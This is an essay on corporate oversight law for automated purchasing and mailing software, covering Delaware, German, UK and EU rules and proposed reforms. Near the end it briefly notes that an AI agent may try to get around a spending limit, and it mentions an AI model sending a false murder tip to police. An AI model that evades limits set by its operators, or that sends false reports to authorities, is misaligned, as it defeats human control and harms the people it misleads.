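An officer's duty normally covers only their own area. According to Jenner & Block, the Court of Chancery ruled in September 2025 that claims could proceed against the chief executive and chief scientific officer of the drug maker Teligent, who allegedly knew about problems with the drug regulator and didn't tell the board. The court dismissed the claim against the finance chief, whose core work didn't cover the regulator's requirements.

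Responsibility for the faulty reload would be hard to assign. The head of IT is responsible for the data warehouse, the head of purchasing for the ordering rule, and perhaps the finance chief for the missing spending limit. Each could say, with some justification, that the failure was someone else's. The company can prevent this by naming one officer responsible for each rule that spends money or writes to customers, and by recording who has to tell the board when the rule goes wrong.

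That officer faces two kinds of claim. If they knew of a serious problem and kept quiet, the plaintiff can bring an oversight claim but must prove bad faith, as with a director. Approving an ordering rule without any limit is a decision, so gross negligence would be enough. The business judgment rule would still help an officer who had tested the ordering rule on last year's sales. It would help much less if the officer had turned the ordering rule on the same afternoon a colleague pointed out that one data fault could cause the system to spend $50 million.

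### Two ways to breach, and why most suits fail

Directors can breach the duty of oversight by setting up no reporting system at all, as Blue Bell's board allegedly did. They can also breach it by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, which includes ignoring a warning, or "red flag". Both kinds of breach require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. A system that works badly or a poor response to a warning isn't enough.

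A shareholder has to show this very early. Because the claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board only if at least half the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially, for instance because they probably face liability themselves. The complaint must support this with specific facts, before the shareholder has access to the other side's e-mails or witnesses. Shareholders can ask for company records, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Those documents wouldn't normally include an unread alert in a purchasing manager's inbox.

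The Court of Chancery's second Boeing ruling, from August 2026, shows how much protection a working system gives. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and nobody had put them back. Shareholders sued again, but this time the company's records helped the directors. Safety had been on the agenda of every board meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

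The shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on problems reported in three years of board papers, such as inexperienced workers, defective parts and missing records, and called nearly all of them red flags. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn disagreed, and worried that under their theory thorough reporting would become evidence of disloyalty. In Zurn's account, a red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, make it clear that the board needs to act, and resemble what later went wrong.

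One item came close to showing bad faith. Workers were certifying production steps they hadn't properly completed, and in 2023 management told the board that two years of effort had not brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no bad faith, because management was looking for the causes, retraining staff and reporting back. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the ruling as narrower than other recent ones.

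Several oversight claims survived dismissal in the two years after *Marchand*, but the Court of Chancery has mostly dismissed such claims since 2023, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). In 2026, however, the court let shareholders of eXp World Holdings sue directors and officers who had allegedly ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

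Almost no claim has reached a verdict. Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion from its directors over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The trial opened in July 2025 and soon ended in a settlement, which the court approved the next spring at $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). When the hearings ended in March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as very likely, although testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

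### An over-order is usually a business risk

The retailer's shareholder has a further problem, because the courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight to breaches of the law and to safety. In 2009 shareholders of Citigroup argued that its directors had ignored public warnings about the mortgage market before the bank lost billions of dollars. The Court of Chancery refused to treat that as a failure of oversight. It reasoned that companies earn money by taking risks, and that a judge who reviews a risk after it has gone wrong can hardly avoid hindsight. Compliance with the law is different, because directors have no discretion to let a company break it.

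The court took the same approach in a 2022 case against the directors of SolarWinds, who had done little about cybersecurity before hackers used the company's software to get into its customers' systems. The hackers had committed the crime, and the shareholders couldn't point to a law the company itself had broken. The judge noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, but could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

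Buying too much coffee is almost purely a business risk. Even if an auditor had twice told the retailer's board that the ordering account had no spending limit, and management had twice replied that it was working on one, the second Boeing ruling suggests that the directors would not be liable. The case against them would be stronger if the auditor had warned that one data fault could bankrupt the company and the board had dropped the subject. The rulings refer to companies "headed for a corporate trauma" as well as companies breaking the law, and a $50 million order at a business that normally holds $3 million of stock might qualify. But other passages in the same rulings require a legal violation, and nobody has won a case on this theory.

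Legal duties also depend on the industry. Leaving out a limit on orders is a poor business decision for a retailer, but it was a breach of the law for Knight Capital, whose runaway orders were much like the retailer's. A federal rule required Knight, as a broker, to have controls that would stop them.

The duty of oversight applies more clearly when the software's automatic actions break the law. For example, the retailer's discount rule might keep sending offers to people who have unsubscribed. If 300 of the 6,000 recipients had opted out, the maximum penalties for one mailing would exceed $15 million, although regulators seldom ask for close to that. One such mailing is a mistake, but if the regulator then writes to the company, the letter reaches the board, and the mailings continue for another six months with no response, the directors have ignored a warning about a continuing breach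 of the law.

The legal position is even worse if someone works out that the discounts earn more than the likely fines and leaves the rule on. Robert Rhee (2026), writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats knowingly breaking the law as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. The leading case concerns Massey Energy, whose chief executive allegedly put miners at risk to save money. Profit is no defence to such a claim, and the business judgment rule doesn't apply.

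False accounts can lead to a similar claim. The retailer's faulty demand figures could lead it to overstate the value of its unsold stock, in breach of the federal rules on records and accounting controls. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against directors of Kandi, a vehicle maker that had disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial reporting and later had to correct three years of accounts. Kandi's audit committee met rarely and briefly, and the court inferred that its members weren't making a real effort. If the retailer's audit committee learns of a fault in the stock figures, it should therefore ask when management will fix it and record the answer.

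### When software decides what the board hears

Many companies also use software to report problems. It screens transactions, sorts employees' complaints and selects which anomalies to pass on, so it influences which warnings directors see. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Matera calls this a move from red flags that people can detect to "algorithmically mediated black boxes".

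Matera accepts that directors can't consciously ignore a warning that never reached them, so if the software misses a fraud, the lack of an alert proves nothing against the board. But if directors receive information that the monitoring itself is failing, Matera would count that as a second-order red flag. Examples are a model that grows less accurate as conditions change, a falling number of alerts, or complaints from regulators and whistleblowers about problems the software never reported.

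Suppose the retailer's screening software normally sends the audit committee a dozen unusual orders a month. After an update, it sends none for three months. During that time, the committee also hears that several suppliers have phoned to question strange quantities. Each fact alone has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the software has stopped detecting anything. In Matera's view, directors who knew both facts and did nothing would be at risk.

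To avoid this, Matera recommends that boards put a manager in charge of each monitoring system, receive regular reports on how well it performs, and make sure the people who run it can't block bad news about it. The McDonald's ruling would require officers who work close to the system to pass such news on.

Matera's own conclusion that AI changes the evidence in these cases but not the standard limits the argument. Liability still depends on bad faith. A board that never tested its monitoring software may have been negligent, but negligence isn't enough for liability. Matera also sometimes makes the precedents sound stricter than they were. For example, the article presents *Stone v. Ritter* as a case about failing to respond to repeated violations, but the AmSouth directors won.

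The second Boeing ruling, five months after Matera's article, also makes second-order warnings harder to use as red flags. If two years without improvement in false safety records were no red flag, then a slide showing that the screening software misses one anomaly in ten, with a plan to retrain it, surely isn't one either. Under the doctrine, software that filters out bad news also has the awkward effect of reducing directors' exposure to liability, because they know less. The only limit on this is the requirement to have a reporting system, which a board can meet with an honest attempt to set one up.

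Lawyers who advise companies mostly expect the existing cases to cover these systems. The law firm Akerman predicts that Delaware courts will apply those cases to AI "without modification". *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, goes further and suggests that some AI failure might be the extreme case that the SolarWinds judge imagined. That seems possible for a company whose main product is an AI system, but unlikely for a shop with an automatic ordering rule.

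### Cases about AI so far

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Bongiorno and colleagues expect such cases to be difficult to investigate because it can be hard to establish why a model behaved as it did.

In the nearest case, a shareholder alleged in 2024 that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the shareholder hadn't shown that it was pointless to ask the board first, according to Law360 (2024). In 2026 the same court found that false claims about a working AI product can amount to fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports. That ruling protects investors from false claims,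 but it doesn't settle how closely a board must watch the AI its company uses.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

In Germany and the United Kingdom the $2 million claim would start from a stricter standard, because ordinary negligence is enough.

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company on its own responsibility under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, and a supervisory board appoints and oversees it. Section 93 requires managers to use the care of "a diligent and conscientious" manager. Under its business judgment rule, managers do not breach this duty if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the company's good. In a dispute over whether a manager took enough care, the manager has to prove it. Records of what the managers knew about the ordering rule, and why they accepted it, would therefore be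 their main defence.

Section 91 of the German Stock Corporation Act applies more directly to automatic orders than anything in the Delaware statute. It requires the management board to set up a monitoring system that detects threats to the company's existence early. Since 2021, listed companies have also needed an appropriate and effective system of internal control and risk management. A retailer with almost $300 million of annual sales could survive a $2 million loss, but $50 million of orders in one night would threaten its existence. A management board that had no means of detecting such orders would have trouble showing that it had complied.

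German courts have enforced the duty to build control systems. In 2013 a Munich court ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former finance chief of Siemens, to pay €15 million because the company's controls had failed to prevent bribery. He later settled for €2.5 million. That case, like most of Delaware's, involved lawbreaking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also ruled that managers who rely on expert advice must give the full facts to an independent and qualified adviser, and then check whether the answer is plausible. Software might not count as such an adviser, but checking whether its output is plausible is still a good habit for anyone who receives it. An order for ten times the usual quantity would fail that check.

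In the United Kingdom, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they honestly think most likely to promote the company's success. In doing so, they must consider several matters, including the company's relationships with suppliers and customers. For example, a board could consider what happens to a supplier who has packed 4,000 units of fresh food that the software ordered by mistake. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and a director who always accepts the software's proposal may not be doing so. Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonable person in the same role, and sets a higher standard for directors with special knowledge. The law therefore expects more of a former software engineer than of a marketing specialist in overseeing such software.

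Delegating work doesn't end these duties. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost more than £800 million. Leeson both made the trades and ran the office that recorded them, and an internal audit had warned about this the year before. The High Court later disqualified three former Barings directors from running companies. It held that directors may delegate, but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise the people they delegate to. A single user account that can both order goods and record their delivery combines roles much as Leeson's job did.

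| | Delaware | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault needed for failing to supervise | Bad faith | Negligence | Negligence |
| Who has to prove it | The plaintiff | The manager has to disprove it | The plaintiff |
| Can the company excuse carelessness in advance? | Yes, for directors | No | No |
| Who usually brings the claim | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | The supervisory board or an insolvency administrator | New owners or a liquidator |

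German law also limits the liability insurance a company can buy for its managers. The policy must leave them to pay at least 10% of any damage, up to a cap linked to their salary, so a manager liable for the $2 million could owe $200,000. But managers may insure that share themselves, and they commonly do.

Lawsuits are rarer than these stricter standards might suggest. A supervisory board may not want to publicise its company's failure, and British courts rarely let shareholders sue on a company's behalf. In 2023 the High Court refused to let the environmental group ClientEarth, a small shareholder, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy, partly because judges are badly placed to weigh the competing considerations in running a large business. Delaware's courts are similarly reluctant to intervene, although British law has no formal business judgment rule. British boards may feel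 more pressure from the corporate governance code than from lawsuits. Under the code, for financial years from 2026, the boards of listed companies should declare whether their material controls, including operational ones, worked, or explain why they have not made that declaration.

Australian law also requires reasonable care and diligence. In his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, expects this duty to include being familiar, "and perhaps very familiar", with how the company uses AI from day to day. Boards may not be ready for that. Bell cites a 2025 PwC survey of 638 American directors in which 38% said their boards weren't getting enough education about AI.

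In the EU, the AI Act may add to what courts expect. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that the Act calls into question the reasons courts defer to directors. The Act's strictest requirements apply to uses such as hiring and consumer credit, so they would rarely affect an ordering rule. But if a retailer's software refuses customers credit, a choice the retailer had treated as business judgment could now be a matter of legal compliance.

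## What should company law require beyond today's duties?

Directors of a Delaware company can therefore let software spend $50 million in a night without discussing it, and they will probably owe no damages. Some lawyers think that is acceptable and would leave the law as it is. Others would reserve certain decisions for people, require particular controls, or make it easier to claim compensation when the software goes wrong.

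Two of the retailer's accidents can help test these proposals. In the over-order, a faulty reload caused $50 million of orders, and the retailer lost $2 million after settling with its suppliers. In the mistaken e-mail, the retailer offered 6,000 customers a $40 item for $3, and it would have lost $66,000 if half of them had bought one. For each proposal, we can ask whether it would have prevented the accident, who would have been held responsible, and what it would cost a company that owns a single coffee shop.

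### The case for leaving the law alone

The existing duties are broad enough to cover software that didn't exist when the courts framed them. Delaware's judges extended the duty of oversight to officers in 2023 without a new statute, and they could treat software that places orders much as they treat a purchasing department. A detailed statute is more likely to go out of date, and one written in 2018 would have given no useful guidance on language models that place orders.

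Judges also know little about software, and they already leave most business decisions alone. Helleringer and Moeslein (*AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, 2025) note that American and German law protect directors explicitly, while directors in Britain and France rely on procedural hurdles and rules of evidence. Moeslein quotes William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, who thought courts "institutionally poorly equipped" even to say how much information a board should gather before deciding.

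The argument from incentives is harder to answer. Suppose automatic ordering saves the retailer $400,000 a year but carries a 1% annual chance of an accident that costs $2 million. The accident costs an average of $20,000 a year, leaving the retailer with an average gain of $380,000. But if the head of purchasing has to repay such losses personally, they face a 1% annual risk of ruin and see very little of the gain, so it would be sensible for them to switch the software off. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, and most would rather bear an occasional $2 million loss than employ managers who refuse every risk.

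That reasoning works as long as the company bears the whole loss. The retailer has every reason to protect its own $2 million, but less reason to protect a supplier that has packed 3,600 surplus units of fresh food and may not recover all its costs, or the staff who lose their jobs if the orders bankrupt the company.

A judge does not need to understand the software to decide whether the ordering account had a spending limit, who received the warnings and how they responded. These are ordinary questions of fact.

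A further objection is that automated decisions may leave a court with no human judgment to trust. Oxford Law Blogs' *Ownership and Trust* (2024) describes a kind of bargain, in which board members must take responsibility for their decisions and the law in return trusts their judgment. These rules developed around people working with other people, so it is unclear whose judgment a court would be respecting if nobody at the retailer chose 4,000 units. For a reorder rule, the best answer is the judgment of whoever approved the rule, and the bargain holds only if that person actually thought about it.

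### Decisions that must stay with people

Company law in many countries already reserves some decisions for the board. Moeslein cites a New Zealand judge who held that directors may delegate powers and functions but not "the management function itself", and finds a similar limit in American and Swiss law. According to the Swiss legislative materials, the board must set the company's strategic goals, choose the means of reaching them and check progress. Moeslein would apply the same limit to software, so a program could decide how much coffee to buy but not whether the company should keep selling it.

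Moeslein thinks directors need a basic understanding of how the software works to supervise it, though not of its code, and suggests that people may have to double-check its decisions. Checking the retailer's 18,000 orders a year, at two minutes each, would take 600 hours and cost $27,000 in wages. It would probably have prevented the over-order, if only because the reviewer would have found 500 requests that morning instead of 50, which would take nearly 17 hours to check. On ordinary nights, given the evidence on how people approve long lists, the company would mostly be paying reviewers to approve orders without really checking them.

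A duty to have a person approve mass e-mails makes much more sense. One person can check all 6,000 messages by reading a single template, which takes a minute or two. If the screen shows the usual price beside the offer, the reviewer has a good chance of noticing that a $40 item is being offered for $3. The coffee shop could easily afford this review.

German law suggests a narrower rule. Under the prevailing view, the management board can't delegate the decision on whether and how far the company should use AI. It may let software settle individual matters, but it must keep the power to switch the software off and can't commit itself in advance to accept every result. Lawyers derive the requirement for an off switch from section 91 of the Stock Corporation Act, which deals with threats to the company's existence. A board that had to decide on automatic ordering itself might well have asked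 how much the company could lose in one night. However, this view concerns AI, and the program that placed the retailer's $50 million of orders used an ordinary formula.

Moeslein also considers companies with software on the board. Since a program doesn't fear bankruptcy or disgrace, duties enforced by penalties after the fact would lose much of their force, and the law would have to require checks on algorithms before companies use them. Shareholders and company law judges lack the technical knowledge for that, so a state agency might have to do it, which Moeslein fears could undermine companies' freedom to run their business. An agency would also have approved the retailer's software, since only the data were wrong. In the 2025 revision of the same work, Moeslein still expects more control in advance and still accepts that boards may delegate decisions as long as they keep ultimate oversight.

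Directors might one day breach their duty of care by refusing to use such software. Moeslein thinks that once forecasting software becomes standard, a board that does without it may look unreasonable. If a reform then made officers liable for the software's mistakes, they would risk liability whether or not they used it.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act hardly touches software that orders goods. Its heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a machine or a medical device. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act. Ordering goods isn't on that list, which includes employment, education, credit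 assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the safety category. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance don't qualify. An agent that orders spare parts for a factory therefore falls outside the category, even if a late part stops a machine.

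The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

A retailer may still have high-risk software in another department, such as a program that screens job applicants. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* explains that companies must assess a group of agents from end to end, so splitting such a program into several agents wouldn't take it out of the high-risk category.

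Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat even an agent that only buys coffee as high-risk if its provider advertises it for any kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Two agents that place identical orders could then be classified differently because of the wording of their sales brochures. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission published this version for comment.

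Some lighter duties cover ordinary business agents. According to the law firm COBALT, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, customers must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Companies must also support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, though the July amendment softened this duty. Neither duty would have prevented the over-order or the e-mail.

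Montagnani and Passador argue that the Act matters to boards even though it places no duties on directors. It makes companies document their AI systems, anticipate risks and keep people in charge, and those practices may shape what courts expect of a careful board. They reinterpret directors' existing duties rather than add new ones, so that care includes enough technical knowledge to question the software, and loyalty includes weighing its efficiency against its effects on other people. They argue that courts should continue to defer to directors only where software supports human judgment and doesn't replace it.

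They also warn that companies could document oversight without exercising it. The retailer could have a risk assessment, training certificates and signed minutes for its ordering software, and still set no limit on what the software can spend. A judge who looked only at those documents would probably be satisfied.

Their argument applies better to hiring and lending than to purchasing, because a board may well rely on a model's output when it sets hiring or lending policy. The retailer's board decides, or should decide, to have software buy stock under a rule, rather than approving each order, such as the one for 4,000 units of item 317. A court can examine that human decision in the usual way.

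### Officers, registers, audits and committees

Most of the practical proposals would turn the habits of careful companies into legal requirements. They differ a great deal in what they would have achieved:

| Requirement | Would it have prevented the over-order? | Would it have prevented the e-mail? | Who would have answered? | Cost to the one-shop company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named officer for each rule | Not by itself | Not by itself | That officer | Almost none, since the owner does everything |
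| A register of automatic actions | Only if a reader noticed the missing limit | Only if a reader noticed that nobody checked prices | Whoever keeps it | About an hour a year |
| Limits that the software can't exceed | Yes, or it would have cut the orders to $1 million | Yes, with a limit on the total discount | Whoever set the limit | One setting, if the software has it |
| A yearly outside audit | Perhaps | Perhaps | The auditor, in part | Several thousand dollars |
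| Public disclosure | Unlikely | No | The board | None, if it covers only listed companies |
| A board committee | Only if it asked about the worst night | Unlikely | Its members | Pointless with one director |

Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that part, regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar requirement for automated software would have settled the argument between the heads of IT, purchasing and finance about whose failure the over-order was. But a company might name a junior analyst and blame them for everything, so the law would have to insist on someone with the authority to stop the software's rule and the budget to fix it.

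An entry in the register could be short. For the ordering rule, it would list the event that starts it, its user account, the most it can spend in a night, the person to phone and the date somebody last tested the stop switch. The retailer would have been uncomfortable filling in the spending limit, because the rule had none.

The GDPR already requires a similar register, which lists how a company uses personal data. As adopted in 2016, it exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees, but only if they processed such data occasionally. Even a coffee shop runs a payroll every month, so the exemption helped hardly anyone. A register of automatic actions should therefore exempt actions that involve small sums, rather than companies with few employees.

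Outside audits are hard to justify for small companies. If someone at the coffee shop types 1,000 bags instead of 100, at $8 a bag, the mistake costs at most $7,200. If that happens once in ten years, it costs an average of $720 a year, far less than an auditor's fee of, say, $5,000. Congress made a similar compromise in 2010, when it exempted smaller listed companies from the outside audit of their internal controls, largely because of the cost.

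An audit might save the retailer at least as much as it cost, but only if the auditor gave the software false sales data and checked what, if anything, stopped the resulting orders.

A milder proposal, made in Germany, would add a statement on AI to the corporate governance report that listed companies publish each year, covering how the company uses, organises and monitors it. Such statements tend to turn into standard wording that would fit any company. A figure for how much money the software can commit would be more informative. If the retailer had reported that its software could commit $50 million in a night, against $3 million of stock, its lenders and suppliers would probably have asked about it.

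In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller make a case for a separate board committee on data governance, meaning the quality of a company's data, the choice and testing of its models, and the fit between their predictions and the company's goals. They think outside directors may be good at this because the questions are similar across companies. They also worry about what they call dashboard myopia, a habit of managing whatever is easy to measure. Few boards had a similar committee when they wrote. About 3% of American public companies had a technology committee in 2013, and fewer than 7% had a compliance committee in 2017, so the audit committee usually took on the extra work.

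The retailer's faulty reload was a failure of data governance in this sense. But a committee that meets four times a year can't catch an error that does its damage overnight, so it can only make sure beforehand that somebody has set a limit.

### Making somebody pay

Liability rules let the company choose its controls and make somebody pay when those controls fail. Armour and Eidenmüller focus mainly on companies run entirely by software, without human directors. They expect the first ones to be subsidiaries with one narrow task, such as owning a single self-driving taxi. Some places already allow such companies. Cayman Islands law doesn't require directors to be human, and on one reading a Delaware company can do without a board if its charter says so.

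But such a company may have no money and no managers to sue. Suppose the retailer moves its purchasing into a subsidiary with $1 million of capital, and the faulty reload happens there. The subsidiary orders 2 million units at $25 and refuses them all. Its suppliers lose their profit of $5 a unit, or $10 million in total, and will recover at most $1 million.

Armour and Eidenmüller propose that a self-driving company should be strictly liable for "algorithmic failure", which they define as an unlawful act by an algorithm that causes physical or financial harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Courts would struggle to decide how careful a company should be with such software, and even a careful company can cause a lot of harm by running a risky system very often. The company using the software would be liable, not its vendor, because the company decides how to deploy it and can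 usually prevent the harm most cheaply. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that strict liability would discourage some useful innovation.

A company without money can't pay damages, so the law would also require it to buy liability insurance before registering. Insurers would charge more for riskier software. Armour and Eidenmüller consider making each shareholder liable for a share of the damages instead, but owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies, so insurance looks more practical.

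The strict liability rule would make little difference to the over-order, because ordering too much isn't unlawful and suppliers with a contract don't have to prove carelessness anyway. Compulsory insurance would help the suppliers of the $1 million subsidiary more, if it also covered unpaid contracts. An insurer would want to know how much the software could order in a night and would probably insist on a limit. But those suppliers could also protect themselves by asking the parent company for a guarantee before accepting any orders. Armour and Eidenmüller's case is strongest for people who can't protect themselves in advance, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi.

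Under strict liability, customers misled by the mistaken e-mail wouldn't have to prove carelessness, though most of their claims would be for the cost of a trip to the shop. The insurance requirement wouldn't apply because the coffee shop has a human director.

Armour and Eidenmüller would also change the law for companies that still have human directors. They argue that a duty that requires only good faith gives directors little reason to take compliance seriously, and that the business judgment rule shouldn't limit directors' liability when poor data governance harms outsiders. Restricting the rule this way would answer the complaint about the supplier with the surplus food without changing directors' liability for losses that stay inside the company. It would be awkward to apply, though, because once the retailer has compensated the supplier, the retailer bears the loss itself, and a court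 would have to decide whether that loss still counts as harm to an outsider.

Another proposal, from 2026, would simplify Delaware's oversight lawsuit by reducing procedural hurdles for shareholders who bring proper evidence in good faith. It might also extend the right to sue to other people whom the oversight failure materially affects. Procedure is only part of the problem for the retailer's shareholder, who must also prove bad faith. If the new lawsuit kept that test, the shareholder would get into court sooner but still lose. If it required only negligence, judges would be reviewing stock levels with hindsight, and the head of purchasing would again have good reason to switch the software off.

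Extending the right to sue would help the supplier more, but the supplier already has a contract with the retailer, so a claim against the directors would matter mainly if the retailer couldn't pay. In the one-shop company, the director is usually also the only shareholder, so making shareholder lawsuits easier would change nothing.

### The rule that stockbrokers already follow

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to the exchanges under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether a person or a program creates the orders.

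The broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the broker or the customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that have an abnormal price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that customers can't loosen them. It must review the checks at least once a year and keep a record of the review. The chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule and that the review took place.

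Germany has a similar rule for firms that trade by algorithm. They must have suitable thresholds and ceilings, and their systems must prevent erroneous orders. Moeslein thinks much the same standard should apply to any directors who hand management tasks to software, and sees it as part of their existing duties. If courts agreed, no new statute would be needed.

Much of the American rule would carry over to purchasing. The retailer's enterprise system can enforce limits on single orders, nightly totals and total stock before any order goes out. With those limits enforced, the over-order would have caused only a day's delay. Under the direct control requirement, neither the ordering software nor its vendor could change the limits. The retailer rents most of its software, so it would control the settings but not the servers.

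The same idea works for e-mail if the company measures the discount. If it offers a $40 item for $30 to 6,000 people and each buys no more than one, the discounts total at most $60,000. If the e-mail mistakenly says $3, the maximum is $222,000. With a limit of $100,000, the mailing program would send the correct offer and hold the wrong one. To do this, it would need to look up the normal price in the enterprise system, which the retailer's program doesn't currently do.

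Other parts of the rule depend on the nature of financial markets. A trade takes a fraction of a second, is very hard to undo, and can move prices for people who had no part in it. By contrast, a retailer may have a few hours to cancel some orders before the supplier starts packing. Brokers also need a licence, must hold a minimum of capital and receive visits from examiners. Nobody examines a retailer's purchasing, so its chief executive's certificate could easily be filed and ignored.

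Purchasing is in one respect easier to control than trading, because a wrongly blocked order delays the retailer by only a day, whereas a broker's customer may lose a good price within seconds.

Even a binding rule doesn't guarantee that controls work. Knight Capital was already subject to the market access rule when it lost $460 million. It paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. Its chief executive had certified only that the firm had processes for complying, not that its controls complied.

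A law that only required ordering software to warn somebody, without limiting what it could order, would invite errors like one at Citigroup in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm after the trader dismissed a pop-up with hundreds of warnings, of which only the first few lines were visible. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

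### The size of the action or the kind of software?

Three different programs could have placed the retailer's $50 million of orders, and the supplier would have received the same orders from each. One is a fixed rule into which somebody typed the wrong figures, another is the formula that recalculates the reorder point every night, and the third is an AI agent that chooses quantities itself. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, and the European Commission stresses that not every automated decision-making system fits that definition. The agent fits it, the formula probably doesn't, and the fixed rule doesn't.

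A law that applied only to AI would therefore have missed the program that caused the over-order, as well as Knight's router and Citigroup's trader. It would also give companies a reason to keep an old, badly tested formula instead of using an agent with proper controls, because the formula would be exempt.

There are still reasons to treat AI separately. An agent is harder to test than a fixed rule and may try to get around a limit. Lawmakers also already have a definition of AI, but they would have to create a measure of size. These points justify extra duties for agents, such as fuller logs and longer trials, but they don't justify exempting other automated software.

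A rule based on size would measure the most money a company's software could commit before a person could stop it, excluding commitments the company can still undo. As an illustration, the law could apply to companies whose software could commit more than 1% of annual sales in a day. These companies would have to name a responsible officer, review their controls every year and have the chief executive certify them. The retailer sells about $290 million of goods a year, so its threshold would be $2.9 million. If its software had no limit, the retailer would be covered. If it set its $1 million nightly limit in the enterprise system, it would fall below the threshold and have no added duties.

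The one-shop company might sell $600,000 a year, which gives a threshold of $6,000 a day. Its normal coffee order costs $800. It could stay outside the law by changing one setting to limit orders to 300 bags, or $2,400.

The EU takes a different approach to smaller companies. Its July amendment simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But a company's size is becoming a poor guide to the harm it can do, because five people with a few AI agents can now place as many orders as a purchasing department.

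Companies could reduce their figure without buying less by making automatic actions reversible. If the retailer's suppliers agree that it may cancel any automatic order within 24 hours, those orders needn't count toward the figure until the 24 hours have passed. Suppliers would probably charge for that right, and the retailer would learn from the price what its mistakes cost them. Payments would count at once, since money sent to the wrong account is often gone by the next morning. The mailing program could e-mail 60 customers first and wait a day before e-mailing the rest. At $3 an item, a mistake would then put $2,220 at stake instead of $222,000.

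The measure has weaknesses. One per cent of sales is $500 million at a company that sells $50 billion a year, enough to ruin many suppliers, so the law would need a fixed ceiling as well. A company could stay below the threshold by dividing its orders among several programs, unless the law counted them together. A threshold based on money would also miss some harmful messages, such as the false murder tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The law may need a separate rule that a person must send forms and messages to public authorities.

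Lawmakers would also have to choose whether to put the rule in company law or securities law. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for investment with lax laws on self-driving companies, and the same could happen with spending limits. If Delaware required them, a company could incorporate in Nevada. US securities law is harder to escape, because it applies to companies whose shares trade in the US, wherever they are incorporated. The SEC could issue guidance that letting software place orders without a spending limit falls short of the accounting controls that listed companies must already have, though courts might disagree.

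None of this would apply to the coffee shop or any other private company, but their banks and suppliers could set limits by contract. A lender can make a spending limit a condition of a loan, and a coffee supplier can state in its terms that it won't accept an automatic order for more than 300 bags.
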